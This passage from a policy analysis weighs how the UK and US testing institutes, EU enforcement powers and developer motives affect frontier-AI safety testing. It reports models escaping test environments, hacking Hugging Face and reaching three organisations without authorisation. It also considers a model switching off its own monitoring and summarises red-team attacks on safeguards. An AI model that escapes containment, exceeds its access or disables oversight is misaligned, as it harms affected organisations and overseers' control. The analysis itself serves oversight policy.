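The theory also doesn't fit this position neatly. Ayres and Braithwaite mostly had in mind a single regulator that both persuades and punishes, whose inspectors can be friendly because they can also be tough. Separation splits the pyramid between two bodies, with the institute persuading at the base, so somebody has to tell the regulator when persuasion has failed.

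In autumn 2026 Britain used persuasion with no sanction behind it. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models. The talks ran from a gathering the King hosted for AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report of the White House request.

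Persuasion seems to have worked, but Google was not one of the two companies the White House reportedly asked, so access to its model is weak evidence about access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The episode is also not evidence against the pyramid, because the obstacle was another government's policy, and it is not clear that a British threat to fine the companies would have removed it.

### The promise of a statutory footing

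In January 2025 the British government adopted something close to the separation view, under which the law would bind developers but their dealings with the testers would stay voluntary. It agreed with a committee of MPs that AI needed its own legislation, and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also promised to put the UK institute on a statutory footing to strengthen "its voluntary collaboration role with AI developers", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

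An Act of Parliament could establish the institute and strengthen its voluntary role without giving it power over anyone else. Such an Act would not have obliged Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, but it could fix the institute's purpose, protect its budget and set rules for keeping developers' secrets. A developer might share more with an institute that a new minister could not close or redirect at will, as the American administration has been able to do with its own.

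ControlAI cites a similar promise, from the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to support making the institute a regulator. But the version SCL reports describes the institute's role as voluntary, which gives ControlAI's reading little support.

Neither half of the plan became law, and by October 2025 ministers were pointing to existing regulators instead. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. By then the government had begun to add AI provisions to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.

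### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill updates the rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy, health care and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It already relies on a division between experts and enforcers, because the NCSC gives technical help while regulators for each sector enforce the rules.

AI entered the debate through incident reporting. On 5 February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed an amendment, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), that would require companies to state whether an incident involved a machine-learning system failing in a way not previously seen in their sector, even if the harm had been prevented. By October the government was considering a similar idea. Narayan said in his statement that month that it was looking at how companies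 could report near misses and how investigators could properly understand AI incidents, so that others could learn from them.

On 19 October, a week after that statement, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. The government would then consult industry and set out detailed rules in secondary legislation, which ministers make under an Act.

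In a more alarming account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer could fall under the bill as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.

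The two accounts are compatible, because a clause that leaves the detail to later regulations can have a modest purpose and still permit a lot. Ministers could use it only to require incident reports, or they could use everything Smith describes and also compel access. Neither use amounts to binding approval, because the sanctions would punish developers for refusing inspection or testing, not for releasing a model.

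The clause would probably do little for early access even on Smith's reading. A developer becomes a critical supplier because an essential service depends on its product, and no service depends on an unreleased model. The government might use its power over the developer's existing products to ask about the next one, but that would be an indirect route to early access. The clause fits the government's preference for regulating AI where people use it.

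Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it. Smith also objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, which their developers could withhold, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Britain had no law compelling developers to submit models for testing, so such a law cannot have caused the British figure, though introducing one could raise it.

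#### Orders to customers

In the Lords, ministers had also proposed a different kind of power, called "vendor-related directions". A minister could order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to remove or disable them, if their use created a risk to national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. According to UK Parliament's text, it could apply whether or not the supplier was based in Britain.

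The amendments do not single out AI, but the wording seems broad enough to cover a model. If so, a minister could halt the use of an American model in British power stations without giving its developer an order. That would avoid having to enforce British law in California, and the minister would hold the power instead of the institute. But it wouldn't secure any tests, and customers outside essential services could keep using the model.

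The secrecy provisions could make developers less candid with the institute. The minister would normally have to consult the supplier, but could skip this on national security grounds, omit the reasons for the order and forbid the customer to reveal that the order existed. A developer that had recently told the institute about a flaw might lose British customers without learning whether its disclosure was the cause.

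#### Another design, and the bill's progress

In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones instead proposed putting testers and enforcers in the same body, in a clause titled "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers".

*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) collects divided industry reactions to the October plans. An executive at Okta, which sells login security, wanted the bill to consider kill switches. Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks warned against heavy-handed regulation and said mandatory reporting would depend on how the law defined an incident and which organisations it covered. She also pointed out that it took months to come to light that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal. Developers can't report what they don't know, so Baker wanted the reporting duty paired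 with monitoring of what agents do while they run.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, normally one of the last steps before a bill becomes law. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the legislation as progressing through Parliament. Even after the bill passes, the new AI provisions will need the promised consultation and regulations, so as of early December 2026 they imposed no new duties on frontier developers.

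### The Commons committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November goes much further than the bill. Closing several of the ten gaps it identifies would require powers on the ladder, namely a duty to report, compelled access and a halt power.

The committee also wants evidence of safety before release. This is a duty to report if the developer only has to file the evidence, and binding approval if someone must accept it before the launch. The committee treats irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, as a separate gap. Approval makes most sense for these releases, because a halt power can't recall copies that have already been released.

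The committee comes close to the separation view on who should decide which risks society should accept. It says these decisions must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", informed by research institutions. However, the report's summary does not assign each new power to a particular body, which a law would have to do.

| Proposal | Who would hold the power | Place on the ladder |
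|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing, January 2025 | UK institute | Request |
| Lord Clement-Jones's clause | UK institute | Compelled access or higher |
| Government clause, October 2026 | Government | Duty to report; also compelled access, on Smith's account |
| Vendor-related directions | A minister | Halt power over use in essential services |
| Alex Sobel's amendment | A minister | Halt power in emergencies |
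| Commons committee, November 2026 | Not assigned in the summary | Duty to report, compelled access and halt power |

The committee recommends combining these powers with other measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. That duty would affect how candid developers are with the institute, even if the institute had no part in enforcing it. A developer that sought and followed the institute's advice could cite this as evidence of taking care. But one that launched despite a warning could no longer plead ignorance, so some lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to consult the institute.

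By convention the government has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply is due in mid-January 2027. Reynolds has already given part of the answer by objecting to Britain legislating alone, and that objection would apply whichever body Parliament gave the powers to.

### What testers should tell the regulator

However testing and enforcement are separated, policymakers have to decide whether the institute should tell the regulator when it learns something serious. If it must, developers may come to see testers as gathering information for the regulator. But if testers are barred from doing so, the regulator could let a model go on sale that experts elsewhere in government know is dangerous.

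To apply the earlier model of disclosure, let *s* be the chance that testers pass a finding on, and *r* the chance that the regulator then delays the launch. The expected cost of disclosure is *srD*, where *D* is the cost of a delay. In the same invented example, the institute's help is worth $5 million and a delay costs $100 million. If the regulator orders a delay in half the cases it hears about, and there is no penalty for concealment, the developer will disclose a finding only if it thinks the chance that testers will pass it on is below 10%.

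The chance that a finding reaches the regulator depends on the finding. Suppose the law requires testers to pass on only clear evidence that a model has crossed a published danger threshold. Three unexplained runs out of 5,000 would fall well short of that. If the engineer puts the chance of their reaching the regulator at 4%, calling the institute has an expected cost of $2 million, and she calls. A confirmed result that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen would certainly reach the regulator, so disclosing it has an expected cost of $50 million and the barrier between testers and enforcers gives the developer no protection.

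Supporters of separation can reasonably reply that a confirmed result leaves logs and documents behind, so the law can require the developer to report it directly to the regulator and punish concealment. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of more than $90 million would be enough to deter concealment in this example. The barrier would limit what testers could pass on, but the regulator could still get hard evidence from the developer, and the institute would hear the doubts and hunches that are hard to compel by law.

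Separating the two bodies works less well when the institute confirms a suspected problem. If it investigated the three odd runs and established that the model reliably switches off its own monitoring, the regulator would have to know. A developer can foresee this, and if it thinks there is a 20% chance that the institute will confirm the problem, the expected cost of calling the institute rises to $10 million. The developer may then prefer to investigate alone.

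The law could soften this by giving the developer a short period, perhaps a week, to report the finding itself and propose a repair before the institute passed anything on. If early repairs halved the length of any delay, the expected cost would fall back to $5 million and the decision would be close. This applies the pyramid to information, since the institute would pass on the finding only if the developer did nothing. The grace period would work less well when a launch is days away.

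A complete barrier to sharing information between testers and enforcers would be hard to defend. If a model helped someone attack a hospital and the public learned that government scientists had known about the weakness, few ministers would want to defend a law that had required those scientists to keep quiet. Any barrier would therefore need an exception for grave danger, and developers would study its wording closely. A narrow exception with published criteria would discourage candour less than a general right to share whatever seemed important.

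#### Whether the regulator could manage on its own

A regulator that gathers its own evidence needs people who can understand it. Narayan puts the UK institute's technical staff at more than 100, and a second team of that quality would compete with it for the same recruits. The Ada Lovelace Institute would prefer the UK institute to work with sector regulators on tests for particular uses, which avoids duplicating expertise but makes testers and enforcers less separate.

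Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a role for the institute that could ease the shortage, though they do not propose it for this purpose. The institute would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation service would certify private firms that met them. A regulator could then order a test from a certified firm without disrupting the institute's own conversations with developers. The firms would also need access to unreleased models, so developers would have to trust more outsiders with their secrets.

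#### Whether separation would be real

Separate offices alone do not stop testers from sharing information with enforcers. In Washington, the testers already have no enforcement powers, but they belong to the department that imposed the export controls on Anthropic, and no public rule governs what they may pass on.

The UK institute, too, has always reserved the right to share findings with regulators. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that findings help companies strengthen their safeguards, and lists coordination with national security experts, including those at the NCSC, among the government's other measures. A barrier that stopped those exchanges would make Britain less safe. A narrower rule could let findings go to people who repair systems but not to people who punish companies. That rule would be harder to apply to ministers, who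 could be responsible for both groups under the bill's proposals.

Information can also leave the country. According to Telecompaper, the government planned to restrict international sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. A developer might trust a British promise that its disclosures would never reach a British regulator and still worry that they would reach the American government, because a delay in the United States would hurt it far more. To reassure it, Britain would have to keep the institute's confidential material out of these exchanges or obtain a matching promise from the American government.

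## Why developers cooperate without being compelled

A developer's reasons for talking to testers determine how much a promise of confidentiality matters to it. A company that consults an institute for expert help may stop once the institute can delay its launch, but one that wants to stay on good terms with the government may consult it more often. Predictions about the effect of enforcement powers therefore depend on which motives are strongest.

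Companies' own explanations are weak evidence of why they cooperate, because no company is likely to announce that it lets officials test its models in order to avoid legislation. Their behavior when two motives conflicted is better evidence, but there are few such cases.

### Expertise that only governments hold

Some of the knowledge needed to test for weapons risks is secret, so Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, on software that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company already runs the software on conversations with its Claude models and planned to share the method with other developers.

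Microsoft gave the same reason for signing agreements with both institutes in May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the necessary expertise as "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who gives the example of a model that knows classified information and might leak it. A company can hardly test for that when its staff may not know what the secrets are.

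Developers can get this knowledge only from the government, so this motive for cooperating should survive enforcement powers. But it applies only to some dangers. If a model switches off its own monitoring, the developer's engineers probably know more about the cause than any official does. They could also get help from outside government. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points to METR and to Apollo Research, a company that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models.

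### Flaws found free of charge

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of the flaws the two institutes had found in their products. These accounts are the most detailed public evidence of what developers gain from cooperating.

The US institute had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and kept testing it after its release in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was working on and to impersonate the user on other websites. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI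 fixed the problem within one business day.

The UK institute spent that summer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining the software that detects dangerous requests. The institute then tested the new version, and the two teams met about once a week. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Getting around the whole system now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it. CEPA later wrote that OpenAI had fixed all of these weaknesses before it released GPT-5, a stronger claim than the one in OpenAI's own account.

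Both institutes also tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to stop people getting round its models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes got past the filters with hidden instructions and disguised requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually, but one attack exposed a problem with the design, so the company restructured the whole system.

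To get this help, the companies gave testers much more than a finished model. OpenAI let the UK institute read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with a record of known weaknesses. At critical times its staff were in daily contact with the testers, which would be the hardest part of this cooperation to compel by law.

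Both companies wrote for the public and chose which flaws to describe, so their accounts probably show the cooperation at its best. The accounts still suggest that *h*, the value of the institute's help in the earlier model of disclosure, was well above zero. But developers have other sources of help. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, some of it with outside partners.

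Binding approval would weaken this motive more for flaws that take longer to fix. A developer would have little to fear from reporting a flaw it could repair in a day, since the approving body would have no reason to hold up the launch for long. But a flaw that required a new design could delay the launch by weeks, so the developer would have more reason to keep testers away from anything that might reveal one.

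### Reputation

Anthropic names both institutes among its outside testers on its public *Voluntary commitments* page. In a 2025 account, OpenAI claimed that outside analysis builds trust in its systems and that the collaboration is "increasing adoption of AI". When OpenAI offered the US institute early access in 2024, Schwartz observed in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that a government stamp of approval would help with trust and that OpenAI would not want its rivals to get one first. Neither institute certifies models, but a company can still tell customers that government experts tested its product.

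Fear of looking irresponsible can also lead developers to cooperate. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the May 2023 meeting at which Sunak won promises of early access. He asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. After signing it, they would have found it awkward to refuse him.

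Embarrassment did not make the companies agree to everything. When British officials then asked for the model weights, the companies considered this out of the question. The government dropped the request after realising it could do the tests it wanted through a chat interface. According to TIME, officials concluded that it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. The companies did concede one point that worried testers, agreeing not to keep logs of the institute's tests on their servers.

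A developer that volunteers for testing shows the public that it is willing to be examined. A legal duty would remove most of the credit for taking part, because submitting to a compulsory test shows only that a developer obeys the law. Binding approval would offer an official pass instead, which might impress customers more than anything the institutes now provide. But the pass would depend on satisfying the approving body, so a developer that volunteered a fault could risk losing it.

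### Standing with a government that is also a customer

In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not remove the limits that kept the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic fought the designation in court, but Gold reports that it worked closely with the White House throughout. About two months after the designation, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies bypass it and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. A federal court ruled against the designation in August.

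Other companies also had government business to consider. The CSR Journal's *Microsoft, Google, xAI to Provide Models to United States for Security Testing* (2026) notes that the May agreements came shortly after the Pentagon announced deals with seven large technology companies to use AI in classified systems. There is no sign that the Pentagon made testing a condition of those deals, but a company that wants to sell to the government has an obvious reason to agree to testing.

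Developers that stay out can also face public pressure from the government. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House publicly pressed Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing. Meta attended the August meeting about the voluntary framework, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement.

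In September the British and American governments wanted different things from Anthropic, so its handling of Mythos 5.1 offers a rare chance to compare its motives for cooperating. Anthropic left out the UK institute, although by the companies' own published accounts British testing was more useful. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by its American counterpart, though the American testers may have found some that the companies did not publish. Leaving out the UK institute also brought Anthropic bad publicity. If the White House's request was the reason, Anthropic's standing with Washington mattered more to it than both free testing and its reputation.

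That is still the most likely explanation, but Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that the UK institute had been able to test the earlier Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations. Anthropic had since paused some external cybersecurity tests after its models reached real systems, so it may have had security reasons for being more careful.

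Governments would still be customers after passing an enforcement law, so this motive should still lead developers to give access to their models. It is less likely to make them candid about their own faults, since a buyer who hears of a serious flaw may buy from someone else. The motive is also much weaker in Britain. TIME observed that the British government had reason not to antagonise the AI companies, because they could expand or withdraw an industry that it hoped would help the economy.

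### The wish to avert legislation

In May 2026, Axios reported that the leading companies saw a need to work with the White House "to avoid more draconian steps". This is the most direct evidence that they cooperate partly to prevent something worse, and the rest of the evidence comes from the timing of events.

OpenAI and Anthropic's first agreements with the US institute became public on 29 August 2024, when California's legislators were "poised to vote" on an AI safety bill (Waters, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) also described the agreements as coming amid a growing push for regulation. A company that wanted to argue that California's bill was unnecessary could now cite federal testing, and OpenAI's Altman argued that testing should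 happen at the national level.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed a similar pattern. The Commerce Department announced them on 5 May 2026, a day after reports that the administration was considering preclearance of new models. The threat of preclearance looked serious, since on 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

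The one-day gap between the news reports and the agreements proves little by itself. Companies do not negotiate testing in classified environments overnight, so the reports cannot have caused the agreements. The companies could have heard about the plans earlier. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) says officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the previous week, but the article does not mention Microsoft or xAI, which also signed.

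The timing has other explanations. NIST connected the agreements to the administration's AI Action Plan, and the alarm over Mythos in April had made both officials and companies keener on testing. The White House also does not seem to have planned the announcement as a substitute for stricter rules. Gold reports that the White House had the institute delete the notice a few days later because the notice would conflict with the coming executive order.

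In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of the institutes' findings just as another California AI bill cleared the legislature, according to MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025). The timing was a coincidence. The work they described had been going on for months, and with so many AI bills under discussion, almost any announcement about testing will fall close to one.

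#### What the dates imply about a new law

Suppose that the threat of legislation did influence the companies. It is still unclear what they would do if the legislation passed.

Developers might cooperate in order to avoid a law. A developer gives testers early access, and legislators conclude that the voluntary system works. If a law passes anyway, the developer no longer has this reason to cooperate, so it supplies only what the law requires and cancels its weekly calls with the testers. On this reading, enforcement powers would end the cooperation that their supporters hope to build on.

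Developers might instead cooperate because they believe the government will act if they refuse. If so, enforcement powers would make that threat more believable and cooperation more reliable, which is the reasoning behind the enforcement pyramid. The voluntary system would already depend on the threat of government action, and it could weaken if companies came to believe that no law was coming.

The dates of the agreements fit both readings, because cooperation followed a threat each time. The companies' behavior after a threat receded is more informative. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the 2024 bill a month after the first agreements, but the institutes still tested the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released that October and December. Trump's June 2026 order disclaimed preclearance, but the companies still agreed to the voluntary framework in August. If they had been cooperating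 only to stop those particular measures, they could have stopped cooperating once the threat receded.

Neither case is a clean test, because California's legislators returned with a new bill the next year and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed his order. But the two cases suggest that the companies had reasons to cooperate besides defeating a specific proposal.

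Developers may cooperate partly to influence the rules. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft of the order called for 90 days of government access, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order set 30. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then commented on a draft of the framework. A company that had refused to take part would probably have had less say.

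OpenAI's recent statements also look more like an attempt to shape legislation than an attempt to prevent it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wanted the federal government to lead testing through a stronger US institute and states to stay out of highly technical reviews. Two months later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. Calling for a federal law commits a company to little while Congress is deadlocked, but endorsing bills that have already reached a governor's desk is a somewhat stronger commitment.

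OpenAI's proposals centre on testing, independent audits and incident reporting. They do not include approval of each release by a public body, so OpenAI's support for legislation is weak evidence of how it would behave if such approval were required.

Both readings may be right, but about different laws. If a law put the heaviest duties on every developer from the start, a company would gain nothing by volunteering more information. If it began with light duties and let a regulator add stricter ones for companies that withheld information, developers would still have a reason to share it. Even then, the threat of stricter duties would mostly affect behaviour that officials could observe, not whether engineers shared their private suspicions.

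Some people inside the companies may want to share such suspicions anyway. Gold reports that more than 1,300 senior staff at major technology companies signed an open letter asking the government for tools to help slow AI development, and that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. People with those views would probably still talk to an institute with enforcement powers if their employers' lawyers allowed it.

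The table shows how a developer acting on each motive alone would probably respond to three of the powers. It lists the two readings of the wish to avert legislation separately.

| Motive | Duty to report | Compelled access | Binding approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government expertise | Little change | Little change | Developers still seek help, but more guardedly |
| Free discovery of flaws | Little change | Testing continues; developers may offer fewer extras | Weaker, especially for flaws that take long to repair |
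| Reputation | Some credit for prompt reports | Less credit for taking part | Credit for passing, and a reason to hide faults |
| Standing with government | Continues | Continues | Continues for access; weaker for bad news |
| Averting law: cooperation as a price | Developers volunteer less beyond the duty | Developers volunteer less beyond the duty | Developers volunteer least |
| Averting law: response to a threat | Stronger if harsher powers remain in reserve | Stronger if harsher powers remain in reserve | Stronger only if openness speeds approval |

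## Whether AI developers under binding duties have cooperated less

Several governments have already placed duties on frontier developers, so some of these predictions can be compared with what happened. The comparison requires a record of what developers did before and after a duty took effect, and no strong alternative explanation for any change. Few cases meet both conditions. The oldest duty lasted about a year before a new president revoked it, and the strongest has been enforceable for only four months.

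### The European Union's powers over models

The EU's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, since August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained that power. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new powers by article. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order a company to correct a problem (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). A correction can mean taking the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

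The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left these powers unchanged. The amendment postponed separate rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Of the powers on the ladder, the Office therefore has mandatory reporting by developers, compelled access and a halt power. It doesn't have binding approval, so a developer can launch a model in Europe without asking the Office first.

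EU fines are large enough to affect how much developers disclose. In the disclosure model's invented example, a developer with a 1% chance of being caught would disclose only if it faced a possible fine of more than $1.5 billion. The EU could impose a fine that large on a company with annual sales of more than $50 billion. But it would still have to notice what the company left out, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff but cannot impose fines.

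#### Whether the powers reach unreleased models

Stan wrote in an August article that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Lawyers dispute this, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" while a company is developing and testing a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but would if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

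Under Article 92, evaluation is also a follow-up step. The Office can evaluate a model if a company's documents leave its compliance unclear, or if the Office is investigating a serious risk. It would normally do this after the model had reached customers. There is no public sign that any developer has given the Office an unreleased model. Europe's experience therefore provides some evidence about how developers answer a regulator's questions, but very little about early access.

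#### Who signed the code of practice

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, under which a developer gives the Office a report on a model's risks around the time of launch. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

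Some companies seem readier than others to deal with governments, whether or not a law backs the request. Meta, which refused to sign the European code, was also slow to agree to testing in the United States, where no law required it. The five developers that had American testing agreements by May 2026 had all signed at least part of the code. Meta's refusal may therefore not show that facing a binding law made it less willing to do anything extra, as opponents of enforcement would predict.

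#### Before and after August 2026

One of the few first-hand accounts is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe. He describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It called the requests "simple", which Mätzler thought misleading, and asked extra questions of developers whose models pose systemic risks. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which might bring in some of what companies omit. Mätzler's account shows that the Office became more formal, but it doesn't establish that developers became less open in response.

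Developers were not fully open before August either. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but the Office could not yet punish them for failing to report. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post. OpenAI may have believed that the Act did not cover an escape during testing, a view close to Scannell's.

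In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, and the Office sent them after it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Neither the companies nor the Office has published the answers, which would be the best available evidence on candour. Compulsion would have added information if the answers contained more than the earlier documents, but if lawyers had limited them to the literal questions, that would give some support to the fear that compulsion makes companies less candid.

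#### Access to Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The UK institute had tested Mythos before its launch. An opponent of enforcement powers could point out that the UK institute, which has no enforcement powers, got the model first.

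The dates make this a poor argument. For most of those three months the EU could not enforce its rules either, and the powers it has since gained belong to the Commission, not to ENISA. The American export controls of June also interfered with access. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that ENISA lost access while some companies that were early testers kept theirs.

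Anthropic probably agreed to share Mythos 5 after negotiation, perhaps with the EU's new enforcement powers in mind. The Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models. A supporter of enforcement could argue that the powers secured the access, because Anthropic handed over the model about five weeks after they took effect. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) connects the access to Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article lists what developers of risky models must do. The power to obtain a model for evaluation is in Article 92.

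The newer Mythos 5.1 allows a cleaner comparison. BDM reports that ENISA did not have it in September, and neither did the UK institute. Anthropic was withholding the model from both, although ENISA's colleagues could impose large fines and the UK institute could not impose any. American policy probably explains both refusals, and European law was not enough to overcome it.

### The American reporting duty of 2024

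In the United States, a binding duty came before the first testing agreements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the Commerce Department information about their work, including safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in late January 2024 that the administration was about to put the requirement into effect. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

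The duty was still in force when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their voluntary agreements with the US institute that August, and during the joint tests that autumn. After Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the companies kept working with the institute, whose testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that summer.

Voluntary testing thus began while a reporting duty applied and continued after it ended. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to a department that was already compelling them to report, which suggests that not every binding duty makes developers retreat. The duty may have made the agreements easier to sign, since a company that has to hand over its own test results gives up less by letting officials run more tests. But the agreements had other likely causes, including the bill then before California's legislature.

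The arrangement also resembled the separation of testers from enforcers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, collected the compulsory reports. The institute was in NIST, another part of the department, and collected different information from the same companies with their consent.

This duty was mild, however. It applied to companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any public model was thought to have used when Biden signed the order. Boak notes that developers did not yet have to meet a common standard for their tests, so a developer that tested little would have had little to report. The department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order.

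The episode is fairly good evidence that a light reporting duty and voluntary access can coexist, but it doesn't show whether the companies' reports were frank, because the government never published them.

### The state laws

After the federal duty ended, California adopted its own through SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), developers must publish information about their safety practices, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not. Brookings adds that they must update their safety frameworks every year and send regulators a summary each quarter. A safety framework is a document setting out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

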